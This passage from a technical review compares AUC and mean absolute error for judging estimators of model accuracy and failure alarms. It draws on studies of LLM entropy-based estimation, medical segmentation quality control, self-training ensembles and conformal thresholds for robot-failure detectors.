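The rule does not apply to batches that are close together. With a failure limit of 75%, a healthy batch at 76% could have an estimate of 74.5%, and a failed batch at 74% could have an estimate of 75.5%. Both errors are 1.5 points, which most people would call excellent, but the AUC for this pair is 0. This is a weakness of AUC as much as of the estimator, because AUC penalizes ranking a 74% batch above a 76% batch as heavily as ranking a 50% batch above a 90% batch, and few users would mind the first mistake.

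For single answers, the truth is 0 or 1, so the rule applies if every score is less than 0.5 away from the truth. All right answers then score above 0.5 and all wrong ones below. Hardly any real predictor meets this condition, because one wrong answer with a score of 0.9 breaks it, and a calibrated predictor will give some wrong answers scores that high.

A small average error gives no comparable guarantee. An MAE of $m$ over $B$ batches allows a single error of up to $B \times m$ points, within the limits of the 0% to 100% scale. In the earlier case of 95 healthy batches at 90% accuracy and five failed ones at 50%, an estimator that is exact on the healthy batches but reports 95% for the failed ones has an MAE of 5 × 45/100 = 2.25 points. Its AUC is 0 because it ranks every failed batch above every healthy one.

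Averages taken separately over failed and healthy batches say more. Suppose each failed batch is at least $\Delta$ points below each healthy one. To tie or reverse such a pair, the errors on its two batches must together amount to at least $\Delta$ points. Averaging over all pairs gives

$$1 - \text{AUC} \;\le\; \frac{\text{MAE}_F + \text{MAE}_H}{\Delta}$$

where $\text{MAE}_F$ and $\text{MAE}_H$ are the mean absolute errors on failed and healthy batches. An estimator that is always 3 points too low on the hundred batches is thus certain to have an AUC of at least 1 − 6/40 = 0.85, and in fact it has an AUC of 1. For the estimator that reports 95% for the failed batches, the right-hand side is 45/40, which is more than 1 and guarantees nothing.

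The numerator is twice the balanced MAE over these two groups, so a low balanced MAE is better evidence of a good ranking than a low ordinary MAE. However, the inequality is useful only when the gap $\Delta$ is large. If one batch is just above the failure limit and another is just below it, $\Delta$ is too small for the inequality to be useful, even if all the other pairs are far apart.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a low mean absolute error either. An AUC of 1 means that some cut-off separates the failed batches from the healthy ones. It doesn't show where that cut-off lies or how far the estimates are from the true accuracies, and the healthy batches can still be ranked incorrectly among themselves.

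### From a good ranking to good figures

The same ranking of scores is compatible with almost any accuracy estimate. Raising every score to the same positive power preserves their order, but a power close to 0 moves the scores towards 1 and a large power moves them towards 0. For the scores of 0.5 and 0.3, a power of about 0.28 gives 0.82 and 0.71, with a mean of 80%. The estimate is now correct and the AUC is still 1, but choosing 0.28 required already knowing that the accuracy was 80%.

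*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that applying any strictly increasing map to the scores leaves AUC unchanged. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, is a slight exception because it fits a rising step function to labelled data, which can give different scores the same value. *Beyond ECE* (2026) points out that the resulting ties usually change AUC a little. Each tied pair counts as one half, whereas before it counted as one if correctly ordered and zero if wrongly ordered.

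If an estimator's only fault is a common offset, a few labels are enough to correct it. Suppose the estimator that is 15 points too low on all five batches reports 77% for batch 1, and 100 randomly chosen answers from that batch are labeled, giving a measured accuracy of about 92% with a standard error of 2.7 points. Adding the 15-point difference brings all five estimates to within about 3 points of the truth. No correction of this kind can fix the estimator that always reports 78%, because any rule that uses only its output must treat all five batches alike. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *proxymate*, a software package from Meta for checking substitute measurements. They subtract a systematic bias, but they see no remedy for poor discrimination except a different measurement or a retrained model.

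A correction also has to have the right form. With scores of 0.5 and 0.3, a labelled sample at 80% accuracy would suggest adding 34 points to the estimate of 46%. When accuracy drops to 50%, the raw estimate is 40% and the corrected one is 74%, still 24 points too high. It's better to learn the two mean scores from the labelled sample and solve the earlier equation for the accuracy:

$$A = \frac{\hat{A} - \mu_W}{\mu_R - \mu_W} = \frac{0.40 - 0.30}{0.50 - 0.30} = 50\%$$

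A similar correction is well established in quantification, the task of estimating how common each class is in unlabelled data. Moreo (2025) explains in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that the correction assumes each class still looks as it did before, even if its frequency has changed. Here the classes are right and wrong answers. If wrong answers in the new data score 0.4 instead of 0.3, while right answers still score 0.5, the mean at 50% accuracy is 0.45 and the formula gives 75%. The AUC is still 1, but the accuracy estimate is 25 percentage points too high.

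That is why the labels have to come from data that resemble the data in use. Darmon and colleagues describe an attempt to estimate the share of scam accounts on a messaging platform. Experts had labelled about 42,000 accounts from a review queue full of accounts that had already attracted suspicion, and 31.9% of those labelled were scams. Reweighting them to resemble the whole platform gave 3.0%, though this figure is uncertain because a few accounts carried much of the weight. One of the substitute measures under test put the share at 13.9%. Adding the average difference between the expert labels and the measure on the labelled accounts, without reweighting, lowered the estimate only to 10.7%, more than three times the reweighted figure. Meta altered the published numbers for confidentiality but kept their proportions.

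Dey and colleagues try to correct the monitored model's confidence using only labels from before the shift. They train a second model on old labelled answers to predict correctness, run it on new unlabelled answers, and fit an increasing curve that maps the monitored model's confidence to these predictions. The second model's errors don't distort the curve if they cancel out among answers with the same confidence. But if it is 10 points too optimistic at every confidence level, the corrected confidence will be too, and more unlabelled data won't help.

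The method therefore replaces labels with an assumption about the second model's errors. Garg and colleagues proved that accuracy estimators need some assumption, and Dey and colleagues calculate how large the error can be without one. If answers with a given confidence are right 70% of the time in one population and 90% in another, and the two populations look identical in their unlabelled inputs and the second model's predictions, the repaired score is wrong by at least 10 points for one of them.

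## Experiments in which the two metrics favour different estimators

The definitions of the two metrics allow an estimator to do well on one and badly on the other. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens with real estimators, but few research groups have measured both metrics on the same data. The largest recent set of results comes from Entropy Sentinel, a method that Memoli Buffa and Del Corro first published in January 2026.

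### Entropy Sentinel

Entropy Sentinel predicts whether an answer is right from the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is near zero when one token takes almost all of the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. Most services that run language models reveal only the likeliest tokens, so it computes the entropy over the top 20:

$$\tilde{H}^{(t)} = -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top 20}} p_i^{(t)} \log p_i^{(t)}$$

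A 300-token answer yields 300 such values. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) predicts whether the answer is correct from statistics such as the mean, maximum and percentiles of these values. The accuracy estimate is the mean prediction over a benchmark.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested this on nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten mathematics and science benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench). Another language model marked the answers against reference solutions, and its marks agreed with a human's in 99% of 1,000 checked cases. For their main results, they chose two pairs of training benchmarks in advance. One pair, GSM8K and OlympiadBench, covers the widest range of difficulty, and the other, MATH and SciBench, is of medium difficulty. They then used each estimator to estimate accuracy on the eight benchmarks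 outside its training pair.

| Monitored model | MAE, easy and hard pair | Correlation | MAE, medium pair | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 3 points | 0.99 | 9 points | 0.99 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 | 0.98 | 12 | 0.94 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 0.97 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 0.93 | 13 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 0.90 | 17 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 0.98 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 0.97 | 13 | 0.98 |
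| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0.98 | 13 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 0.83 | 19 | 0.94 |

The correlation is between estimated and true accuracy over the eight benchmarks. As with AUC, an offset shared by all estimates doesn't affect it. Training on the medium pair instead of the easy and hard pair raises the MAE for all nine models by 4 to 6 points, while the correlation rises for three models, falls for three and stays the same for three. For GPT-OSS 20B, correlation favours the medium pair even though its MAE is 4 points worse. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the estimators trained on the medium pair are tested on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, which differ so widely in difficulty that a high correlation is easier to reach and a low MAE is harder.

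In an appendix, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compare the error of the batch accuracy estimate with the AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones, for each monitored model and each held-out benchmark. This gives 9 × 8 = 72 points for each training pair. The share of the variation in the error that a straight line through these points accounts for, $R^2$, is 0.005 for the easy and hard pair and 0.097 for the medium pair. Errors stay low even for some combinations where the AUC is close to 0.5. From these results, they conclude that calibration matters and discrimination doesn't.

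An $R^2$ of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, which would be unlikely to arise by chance in 72 independent points. But these points share models and benchmarks, so they are not independent, and the relation may well be noise. Even if it is real, it is weak, so a high AUC on a particular benchmark is very little reason to trust the accuracy estimate there.

### Whether ranking really doesn't matter

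If the error depends mainly on calibration, recalibrating the scores should reduce it. But isotonic regression lowered the median MAE over all training groups and models only from 13 points to 12. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the recalibration used answers from the training benchmarks, and scores calibrated on school arithmetic may not be calibrated on olympiad problems.

The choice of training benchmarks mattered much more. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained predictors on all 385 groups of one to four benchmarks. The median MAE, which varied with the monitored model, was 20 to 27 points with one benchmark and 6 to 16 with four. The best pair, GSM8K and OlympiadBench, had a median MAE of 8.7 points. The worst pair, two hard benchmarks on which the models averaged 14% accuracy, had a median of 25.9. These results fit the paper's explanation that training only on hard questions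 gives a predictor few examples of right answers with low entropy, so its scores are badly calibrated on easier questions. However, MAE and correlation measure calibration only indirectly.

The claim that discrimination doesn't matter is less well supported. The same paper tests versions of average thresholded confidence (ATC) based on 17 different statistics, and reports each statistic's AUC for eight of the models on three benchmarks. For nine of the 17 statistics, the table compares the average of these 24 AUCs with the median MAE of the corresponding version of ATC.

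| Statistic of the answer | Mean AUC | Median MAE of ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the entropies | 0.83 | 9 points |
| Sum of the negative log-probabilities | 0.82 | 9 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.77 | 8 |
| 10th percentile of the entropies | 0.77 | 11 |
| Standard deviation of the entropies | 0.76 | 12 |
| Mean entropy | 0.74 | 15 |
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 17 |
| Kurtosis of the entropies (weight of extreme values) | 0.67 | 19 |
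| Probability of the least likely token | 0.65 | 13 |

Apart from the last row, statistics that rank answers better mostly give better accuracy estimates too. This makes sense because ATC detects a drop in accuracy only if more answers fall on the wrong side of its threshold. If the score were unrelated to correctness, a larger share of wrong answers would not by itself move more answers across. The near-zero $R^2$ is consistent with the table because it describes how one estimator's error varies between datasets, whereas the table compares estimators, which is what someone choosing an estimator needs.

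AUC is less reliable for choosing among the best statistics. The sum of the entropies has a higher AUC than the maximum in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, yet ATC is slightly more accurate with the maximum. Its mean absolute error is 8 points with the maximum and 9 with the sum overall, and 9 and 12 with the easy and hard training pair. Answer length probably explains this. A sum grows with every token, so correct answers to problems that need long solutions can exceed a threshold learned on short ones. Within a single benchmark, length improves the ranking because models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them.

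All these AUCs compare answers within a single benchmark. To estimate accuracy well across benchmarks, an estimator also has to give higher scores on the benchmarks where the monitored model does well. Entropy Sentinel does this, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.99. Its scores separate easy benchmarks from hard ones better than they separate right from wrong answers to similar questions. Monitors of coding agents showed the same pattern.

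### The comparison by Chang and colleagues

In 2023, Chang and colleagues had already made a more direct comparison, using both kinds of metric to score every estimator on the same data. They trained copies of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, either to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative or to perform natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained each copy on a single domain and tested it on others. The review domains were 43 product categories in one experiment and the years 2001 to 2015 in another. The inference domains were kinds of text, such as telephone conversations, government documents and fiction.

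The estimators measure how far a new input is from the training data. One of them uses the monitored model's own internal representations and takes the average distance between the new input's representation and those of the training examples. The alternative that Chang and colleagues propose consists of three measures that don't need access to the monitored model:

- vocabulary drift, which is high when the content words of the new text are rare in the training data;
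- structural drift, which is high when its sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech is unusual;
- semantic drift, which is high when its words have different meanings in context than they had in training.

Chang and colleagues use logistic regression to predict the probability that the monitored model's answer is right, from either the distance or the three drift measures together. They fit the regression only to labelled examples from the training domain, then estimate accuracy on a new domain as the mean predicted probability. They score these estimates by root mean square error (RMSE), not MAE, and report it as a percentage of the error of a baseline that assumes accuracy has not changed.

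| Domains | AUC, distance | AUC, three drift measures | RMSE, distance | RMSE, three drift measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product categories | 0.822 | 0.601 | 82% | 52% |
| Years | 0.834 | 0.596 | 237% | 85% |
| Kinds of text | 0.683 | 0.531 | 142% | 81% |

In all three experiments, the distance ranks answers far better but estimates accuracy worse. In two of them, its estimates are worse than assuming no change. RMSE gives large errors extra weight, so MAE could in principle favour the distance instead. That seems unlikely, because the distance's RMSE is 1.6 to 2.8 times as high.

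Chang and colleagues applied a model trained for inference on telephone conversations to fiction, and its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 84.1%. The three drift measures had an AUC of only 0.532, barely better than guessing, but their accuracy estimate was off by just 0.9 points. The distance had an AUC of 0.702, but its estimate was off by 7.2 points. Assuming no change in accuracy would have given an error of 3.8 points.

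They suggest that training for the task changes the internal representations so that relative distances remain informative but their absolute size becomes misleading in a new domain. The regression is fitted on telephone conversations to predict how likely an error is at a given distance. If distances are larger throughout fiction, for right and wrong answers alike, the estimate shifts but the ranking stays the same.

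The percentages exaggerate the failure. Chang and colleagues report the mean and spread of the changes in accuracy, which imply that the trivial reference had an RMSE of about 1.5 points for product categories, 0.6 for years and 3.4 for kinds of text. The 237% in the table is therefore an error of about 1.4 points, against 0.5 for the drift measures.

Small changes in accuracy also favour estimators that carry little information. The drift measures have an AUC between 0.53 and 0.60, so they barely separate correct answers from failures, and the regression will give most answers a probability close to the old accuracy. The estimate therefore stays close to the old accuracy too, which is nearly right when accuracy moves by a point or two but could be badly wrong after a fall of 30 points. The experiment is thus strong evidence that the best ranker can be a poor estimator of accuracy, but weaker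 evidence that the drift measures are good estimators.

### Earlier experience with medical images

Researchers in medical imaging had already worked on a related problem. Their tools predict the Dice score of a single outline (its overlap with an expert's outline, on a scale from 0 to 1) rather than a model's accuracy on a batch, so their MAEs are in units of Dice and cannot be compared with the figures above. These researchers also tend to judge failure detection by pass-or-fail decisions at one fixed threshold, whereas AUC is calculated over all possible thresholds.

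In *Real-time Prediction of Segmentation Quality*, Robinson, Oktay and colleagues (2018) trained two networks to predict the Dice score of heart outlines on magnetic resonance scans. To train the first, they compared 12,880 outlines with experts' outlines. Its MAE was 0.03, and it correctly classified 97% of outlines as passing or failing at a Dice threshold of 0.7. The second network learned from estimated Dice scores, so it needed far fewer expert outlines. Its MAE was 0.14, more than four times as high, but it still classified 91% of outlines correctly.

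An error affects a decision only if it carries the prediction across the limit. Suppose the true Dice scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the errors don't depend on them. The share of wrong decisions then equals the MAE, as long as the limit is not too close to either end of the scale. Robinson and colleagues balanced their data to spread the scores roughly evenly, so the expected share of wrong decisions is 3% for the better network and 14% for the other. The observed shares were 3% and 9%, which suggests that the second network's errors did less harm near the limit than elsewhere.

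The relation does not hold when the spread is uneven. In *Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation*, Robinson, Valindria and colleagues (2019) tested reverse classification accuracy, the method that had supplied those estimated scores. It deforms each of 100 reference scans with verified outlines to match the new scan, then compares the deformed outlines with the one being tested. The Dice score of the best match is the predicted score.

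| Outlines tested | MAE (Dice) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 4,805 by a random forest, whole heart | 0.035 | 95.4% |
| 900 by a neural network, whole heart | 0.089 | 99.8% |
| The same 900, muscle of the left ventricle only | 0.268 | 5.1% |

The MAE more than doubles from the first row to the second, yet the decisions improve. But all 900 of the neural network's whole-heart outlines were good, so a rule that passed everything would have made no errors. The random forest produced 589 poor outlines, and the method caught only 443 of them (75%), which is not apparent from the 95.4%. In the last row, the predicted scores were consistently too low, so good outlines fell below the limit. Because this error is mostly an offset, a lower limit for the predicted score might have corrected most of the decisions without any change to the method.

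An offset also seems to explain a later conflict between a low MAE and good detection. In *Automatic quality control framework*, Williams, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) studied outlines of white matter lesions in the brain scans of 105 patients. They trained networks to predict the Dice score from the outline and one of three other inputs: the scan, an uncertainty map showing where 20 randomized runs of the outlining model disagree, or an error map showing where a second network fails to reconstruct the scan. They flagged a scan when its predicted Dice score was below 0.75.

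| Further input | MAE (Dice) | Correlation with true Dice | Scans flagged, average per test set of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 0.054 | 0.57 | 2.6 |
| Uncertainty map | 0.049 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| Error map | 0.059 | 0.68 | 4.8 |

The uncertainty map gave the lowest MAE and the error map the highest. Yet the error map led to the most flagged scans, and removing those scans raised the average Dice score of the rest the most, from 0.84 to 0.86. Williams and colleagues conclude that MAE and correlation, which most earlier studies reported, are not enough to judge a quality control system.

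Their explanation is that the predictions from the error map were slightly too low and the other two sets slightly too high. With a fixed limit, low predictions produce more flags. Some of the extra flags were false alarms, since precision was also worse with the error map (0.83 against 0.97). The study doesn't report AUC, and the correlations suggest that the uncertainty map may have ranked the scans at least as well. MAE therefore conflicts with the decisions at one limit, but this doesn't show that AUC would have favoured the error map. Each test set has 21 scans, so a difference of two or three scans would also change the result.

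Some more recent studies in this field measure only the ranking. In *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, Gupta and Singla (2026) score the reliability of a model's polyp outline in a colonoscopy image by its overlap with the outline from a second, separately trained model. On 1,223 images from four public collections, this score had an AUC of 0.960 for detecting outlines with a Dice score below 0.5. They state that they don't aim to predict the exact Dice score, and they report no MAE.

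In 177 of the images, the monitored model had found no polyp. These failures are easy to detect, and without them the AUC fell to 0.876. They would also have lowered an MAE. When the monitored model's outline is empty, its overlap with the second model and its true Dice score are both zero, so using the overlap as an estimate would give zero error on all of these images.

### Estimators that improve on both metrics

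In some experiments, one estimator is better at both estimating accuracy and flagging failures. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) train several additional models and flag every input on which their majority vote differs from the monitored model's answer. They then train the additional models further on the flagged inputs, using the majority vote as a provisional label, so that these models keep disagreeing with the monitored model on those inputs and find more of its errors. After five rounds, the accuracy estimate is the share of unflagged inputs.

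Chen and colleagues tested two ways of building the group of models. One starts each model from different random values, and the other adapts a single model to the new data and keeps a copy after every pass through the data. They compared these two methods with the monitored model's confidence and with proxy risk, an earlier method that trains a model to disagree with the monitored one as much as possible. The tests covered 59 pairs of training and test data in five collections. Chen and colleagues scored error detection by F1 rather than AUC. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught. Each cell below gives the average error of the accuracy estimate in points, then F1.

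| Collection | Confidence | Proxy risk | Random starts | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40.4; 0.467 | 8.5; 0.844 | 16.4; 0.698 | 2.3; 0.881 |
| Office-31 | 5.4; 0.281 | 3.3; 0.605 | 5.1; 0.715 | 2.9; 0.767 |
| Corrupted small photographs | 35.3; 0.505 | 5.3; 0.850 | 14.9; 0.654 | 2.2; 0.872 |
| Wildlife cameras | 38.8; 0.692 | 11.9; 0.755 | 1.5; 0.792 | 3.5; 0.796 |
| Amazon reviews | 29.0; 0.420 | 2.1; 0.417 | 6.5; 0.384 | 1.8; 0.426 |

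The adapted model is best on both metrics in four of the five collections. The two improve together partly because the estimate is simply a count of the flags. Let $n_C$ be the number of errors caught, $n_M$ the number missed and $n_{FA}$ the number of false alarms among $n$ answers. Then

$$|\hat{A} - A| = \frac{|n_{FA} - n_M|}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2n_C}{2n_C + n_{FA} + n_M}$$

A method with few false alarms and few missed errors has a small error in its accuracy estimate and a high F1. But false alarms and missed errors offset each other in the accuracy estimate, while both lower F1. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. A method that flags 20 answers, of which ten are wrong, estimates the accuracy exactly and has an F1 of 0.5. A method that flags 12 answers, all of which are wrong, is 8 points off and has an F1 of 0.75.

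In the table's Office-31 results, proxy risk estimates accuracy better than the models with random starts (3.3 points against 5.1) but detects errors less well (0.605 against 0.715). On the Amazon reviews, confidence and proxy risk have almost the same F1, but their estimation errors are 29.0 and 2.1 points. Even in the study with the best evidence that the two metrics agree, someone who saw only one metric's results would sometimes have picked the wrong method.

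### Combining several measures of uncertainty

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) found that combining several measures of uncertainty made calibration much worse on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The task was to predict from the facts of a case whether the court had found a violation. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gave a probability for each case and a score for each paragraph of its facts. Saka, who works for the legal software company JudicialMind, then used several mathematical methods for weighing evidence to combine the paragraph scores.

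| Prediction, 200 cases | AUC, Opus 4.8 | Calibration error, Opus 4.8 | AUC, GPT-5.5 | Calibration error, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 0.830 | 0.158 | 0.851 | 0.205 |
| Combined paragraph scores | 0.816 | 0.457 | 0.783 | 0.463 |

The expected calibration error more than doubled for both models, and the AUC fell slightly. With only 200 cases, the fall in AUC could be chance, but the rise in calibration error is far too large to be chance. The method of combining the paragraph scores caused this rise, since their plain average had calibration errors of 0.160 and 0.125.

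Saka traces the problem to the rate of violations that the combination assumes. The court had found a violation in 89.8% of the training cases, so the prior odds were about 8.8 to 1. In the combination, a paragraph counts as evidence for a violation only if its own odds are higher than that. A paragraph with a score of 0.70 has odds of 2.3 to 1, so it counts against a violation by a factor of almost four. In one case where the court did find a violation, Opus 4.8 gave a probability of 0.70 and its nine paragraph scores averaged 0.79, but multiplying the odds paragraph by paragraph produced a probability of 0.12.

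Saka later removed almost all of the calibration gap for Opus 4.8 by recalibrating with a single parameter, but fitted and checked this correction on the same cases. The experiment shows how much calibration can change while the ranking stays nearly the same. The AUC here measures how well the predictions separate violations from other cases, not the models' wrong answers from their right ones, so the experiment doesn't test failure detection.

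In the same study, AUC and the Brier score also favour different methods. On the full set of 1,000 cases, with paragraph scores from a simple word-count model, belief propagation had an AUC of 0.820, while Dempster–Shafer combination had 0.541, close to guessing. But Dempster–Shafer had the better Brier score (the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome), at 0.150 against 0.198. Both Brier scores are poor, because the court found a violation in 89.8% of these cases as well, and predicting 0.898 for every case would have scored 0.898 × 0.102 = 0.092.

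### How far the results carry over

An estimator that does well on one task can do badly on another, even with the same monitored model and signal. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also applied Entropy Sentinel to 11 categories of real users' requests to chatbots, such as creative writing, using marks from a language model instead of right-or-wrong grading. They trained on ten categories at a time and predicted the average mark in the eleventh. The batch-level AUC for picking out the four worst categories from these predictions was 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.96 for Phi-3.5-Mini, but 0.50 for Qwen3 4B and 0.25 for Ministral 3 3B. In mathematics and science, the MAE for Ministral 3 3B had been only 7 points.

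With four bad categories and seven others, each of these AUCs is computed from 28 pairs. An AUC of 0.82, which three of the models reached, is not quite statistically significant, and the values near 0.25 and 0.50 are just as uncertain. Still, the spread supports the researchers' advice to validate the method on the particular model and traffic. They also warn that changing the prompt, answer format or sampling temperature can shift the entropies without changing quality, so the predictor needs retraining when they change.

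The choice of monitored models also limits these findings. Chang and colleagues used a small classifier built on a model from 2019, and the largest model in the Entropy Sentinel study has 20 billion parameters. Neither study shows how much the metrics would disagree for today's strongest models. Offsets and cancelling errors can arise with any model, so there is no reason to expect the disagreement to disappear. However, the ranking of particular estimators could easily change.

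Most of the evidence also compares instance-level ranking with the error on batches. Someone who wants to know which hospitals or weeks need attention would need a comparison of batch-level AUC and MAE on the same batches. The chatbot experiment comes close to this, but Memoli Buffa and Del Corro subtracted the average mark of the training categories from each prediction before comparing categories. That removes offsets between the 11 predictors and leaves no figure for the absolute error. A proper test would need dozens of labelled batches on which the monitored model fails, and none of these studies has them.

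## Turning an estimate into an alarm

The simplest alarm flags every batch whose estimated accuracy is below a fixed alarm threshold. Neither MAE nor AUC helps to choose that threshold. AUC averages the share of failures caught over all false-alarm rates, including rates too high to be practical. MAE doesn't take the failure limit into account, so a 5-point error counts the same at 95% accuracy as at 76%, although only the error at 76% can change whether the alarm flags the batch.

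The estimator that reads 15 points low gives estimates of 77%, 73%, 66%, 53% and 45% for the five batches, and its AUC is 1 with a failure limit of 75%. If the alarm threshold is also 75%, the alarm flags both failed batches and two of the three healthy ones. Adding 15 points to every estimate removes both false alarms, and so does lowering the threshold to 60%.

In contrast, the original estimator, with its MAE of 6.2 points, has no threshold that avoids all errors, because it puts batches 3 and 4 in the wrong order. At a threshold of 75%, it raises no false alarms but misses batch 4, which it estimates at 78%. A threshold of 79% catches both failures but also flags a healthy batch.

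### False alarms when failures are rare

At a given threshold, the detection rate $D$ is the share of failed batches that the alarm flags, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of healthy batches that it flags. Whoever has to respond to the alarms will care more about precision, the share of alarms that are real. Precision also depends on the share $\pi$ of batches that fail:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi) F}$$

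Suppose 5% of batches fail, and the alarm catches 80% of the failures and flags 10% of the healthy batches. Of 1,000 batches, 50 fail and the alarm catches 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 healthy ones, so only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 4.2% for half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate.

AUC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. Precision measured on the test batches can be misleading too. If the tester collected as many failed batches as healthy ones, the same alarm would have a precision of 89% in the test.

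In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the formula to tell robot operators how likely an alarm is to be real. They monitor vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. One of their thresholds is guaranteed to flag at most 20% of successful runs and catch at least 35% of failures in time. About 58% of the runs in that experiment failed, so at least 71% of alarms should be real. With a failure rate of 5%, the same two guarantees would ensure a precision of only 8%.

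### Choosing the threshold by cost

The right balance between missed failures and false alarms depends on what each costs. Let $C_M$ be the extra harm done when a failed batch goes unnoticed and $C_F$ the cost of investigating a healthy one. The expected cost per batch at threshold $t$ is

$$\text{cost}(t) = \pi\,(1 - D(t))\,C_M + (1-\pi)\,F(t)\,C_F$$

The best threshold is the one with the lowest loss on labelled batches. The next table shows three thresholds for an invented estimator, again with 50 failures in 1,000 batches. One false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

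| Threshold | Failures missed | False alarms | Precision | Cost if a miss costs 3 | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25 | 19 | 57% | 94 | 269 | 1,269 |
| 70% | 10 | 95 | 30% | 125 | 195 | 595 |
| 75% | 5 | 285 | 14% | 300 | 335 | 535 |

Each threshold is the best of the three for one of the cost ratios. With a ratio of 50, it's worth accepting an alarm that is wrong six times out of seven. A rough estimate of the ratio is enough, since the middle threshold is best for any value between about 5 and 38. But the failure rate $\pi$ has to be the rate expected in use, not the rate in the test. Costs can also depend on circumstances. For the coding agents, a larger token budget lowered the AUC at which stopping runs became worthwhile.

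If the chance that a particular batch has failed is known, the rule is simpler. Flagging the batch is worthwhile when

$$P(\text{failure}) > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If missing a failure is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag every batch with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of having failed.

A report on an alarm should therefore give the threshold, the detection and false-alarm rates at that threshold, and the precision at the failure rate expected in deployment. The rates should be measured on batches that were not used to choose the threshold. The report should also include the counts, so that readers can judge how precise the rates are. An alarm that catches eight of ten failures has a detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%.

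### Conformal thresholds

When nobody can quantify the costs, it may be easier to agree on a limit for false alarms. Conformal prediction turns this limit into a threshold using only healthy cases. Suppose a tester has 99 batches known to be healthy and wants to flag at most 10% of healthy batches. The tester sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest estimate. If a new healthy batch is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, its estimate falls below the threshold with probability 10/100.

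This threshold automatically adjusts to a common offset, so an estimator that reads 15 points low gets a threshold 15 points lower. But the calculation uses no failed batches, so it doesn't guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) scored robot-failure detectors first by AUC and then at conformal thresholds. Their detector, also called SAFE, is a small network that computes a failure score at every step from the internal activations of a vision-language-action model. They calculated the AUC from the highest score in each run. In some of their simulations, failed runs always lasted until the time limit and successful ones ended sooner, so a detector that only counted steps would have had an AUC of 1. To prevent this, they cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one.

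On tasks outside the training data, the two versions of SAFE had average AUCs of 0.78 and 0.77 across four simulated benchmarks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. On a real robot arm, the better version had an AUC of 0.87 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new ones.

For the second evaluation, Gu and colleagues set thresholds with a form of conformal prediction that varies the threshold over the course of a run. They calibrated it on successful runs of familiar tasks. On new tasks, SAFE's false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks. The limit is guaranteed only if scores on new tasks are distributed like scores on the familiar ones, and they may not be. AUC doesn't reveal this problem, because if all scores rise by the same amount, false alarms increase but the ranking stays the same.

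Podolinsky and colleagues measured this effect in simulation, with a 20% limit on the false-alarm rate. They compared a constant conformal threshold, a time-varying one like SAFE's, and a stricter method called Learn-then-Test, which checks each candidate threshold against labelled successes and failures. It accepts a threshold only if the data make it unlikely that the false-alarm rate is above its limit or that the detection rate is below its target, which was 35% here. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

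| Method | Runs of the experiment with a threshold | False alarms, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught in time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant conformal | 14 of 14 | 19.2% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Time-varying conformal | 14 of 14 | 18.0% | 30.7% | 47.0% |
| Learn-then-Test | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 15.5% | 37.0% |

On new tasks, the two conformal thresholds gave far more false alarms than the 20% limit allows. Learn-then-Test found a threshold in seven of the fourteen runs. Its false-alarm rate in those seven was below 20% on average and within the limit in five. It did better partly because it is more conservative. On familiar tasks its false-alarm rate was only half the limit, which left room for it to rise, and it caught fewer failures. The seven runs in which it found a threshold may also have been easier. The lack of a threshold in the other seven is still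 useful information, because a conformal method with enough successes always returns a threshold, however poor the detector.

### AUC at low false-alarm rates

Someone comparing detectors before choosing a threshold can at least leave out the thresholds that nobody would use. Podolinsky and colleagues compute the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-alarm rate of 40%, and count a failure as caught only if the alarm came no later than the failure itself. With $D_{\text{early}}$ as the share of failures caught in time,

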